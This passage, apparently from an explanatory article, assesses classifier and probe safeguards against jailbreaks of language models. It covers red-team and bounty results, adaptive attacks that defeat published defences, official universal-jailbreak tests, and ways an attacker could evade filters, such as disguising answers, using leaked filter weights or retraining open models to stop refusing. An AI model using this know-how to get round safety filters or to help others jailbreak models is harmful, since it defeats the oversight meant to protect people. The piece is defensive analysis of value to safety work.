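To save computation, the final system first uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's inner-layer values, as Metzen and colleagues' image detector does. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic goes to this second check.

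The table compares four versions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Compute use is relative to that of the previous generation of filters.

| System | Human attack attempts | High-risk flaws | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
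| Prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system needs less than 1% extra computation, if the previous generation needed the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, a hundredth of the 5% false-positive rate at which researchers had tested many image detectors.

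The evidence that each version was more robust than the one before is weaker. Testers found one flaw in 198,000 attempts, but they would have expected 1.7 at the flaw rate of the two-stage system without a probe, so the result does not show an improvement. The three newer systems together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the previous generation's rate, but the questions and rewards also changed between tests.

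In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Participants in the bounty programme had also found none for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe's mistakes were less like the classifier's, which is the benefit diverse ensembles are meant to provide. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured this on a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges and chose the weights on the same data. The two-stage design also limits the gain against an adaptive attacker, since an exchange that the probe classifies as safe never reaches the second classifier.

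### Independent and official tests

Defences for language models have often failed adaptive tests, as those for images did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Governments have also begun to test the safeguards of commercial models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But finding one for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, AISI announced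 an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so expert hours may no longer be the right measure of how hard a system is to break.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, compared four models under the same conditions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It automatically recombined known attack techniques and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000.

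These estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The test also covered all of each company's safeguards together, including the model's training to refuse, so it does not show how much the filters contributed.

An official test of a single filter followed a dispute over Claude Fable 5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access for all users, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 redeployed* (2026).

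Anthropic then trained a new classifier, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it before the government lifted the controls. According to the Miami Herald in July 2026, the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms on routine programming requests. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so a false alarm does less harm than a refusal would. The 99% figure measures performance against one known technique, like an image detector's score on the attack it was trained to recognise.

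### What an informed attacker could overcome

Scale is one of several advantages that large filters have over the early image detectors. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. More training data and more kinds of altered examples also helped. An attacker cannot remove this advantage, but it does not guarantee protection against a technique unlike anything in the training data.

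Secrecy and account bans also help, but have the same weaknesses here as for image classifiers. Participants in the Anthropic tests knew the filter's design but not its parameters, and had to work by trial and error, so their results do not cover an attacker with a leaked copy of the filter.

A company can also retrain its filter after each new attack. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. An attacker who keeps a method secret and uses it sparingly may delay a fix for some time.

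The defender's ability to check the model's answer is probably the hardest advantage for an attacker to overcome. Someone who wants dangerous instructions has to receive usable text, which a filter can inspect, whereas an attacker targeting an image classifier needs only a wrong label. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts, about 14% succeeded against a model protected only by its own training, 2% against one with a prompt filter and 0.5% against one that also had an answer filter.

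An attacker can have the model disguise its answer, but the disguise may make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on hard science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This loss of quality plays a similar role to distortion in an image attack. The difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

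This check helps less against prompt injection, because the attacker may want an ordinary action, such as sending an email, that is harmful only because the user did not ask for it. Filters also offer little protection for models whose parameters are public, because anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave the filter out. Jain and colleagues noted that such a user could also retrain the model to stop refusing.
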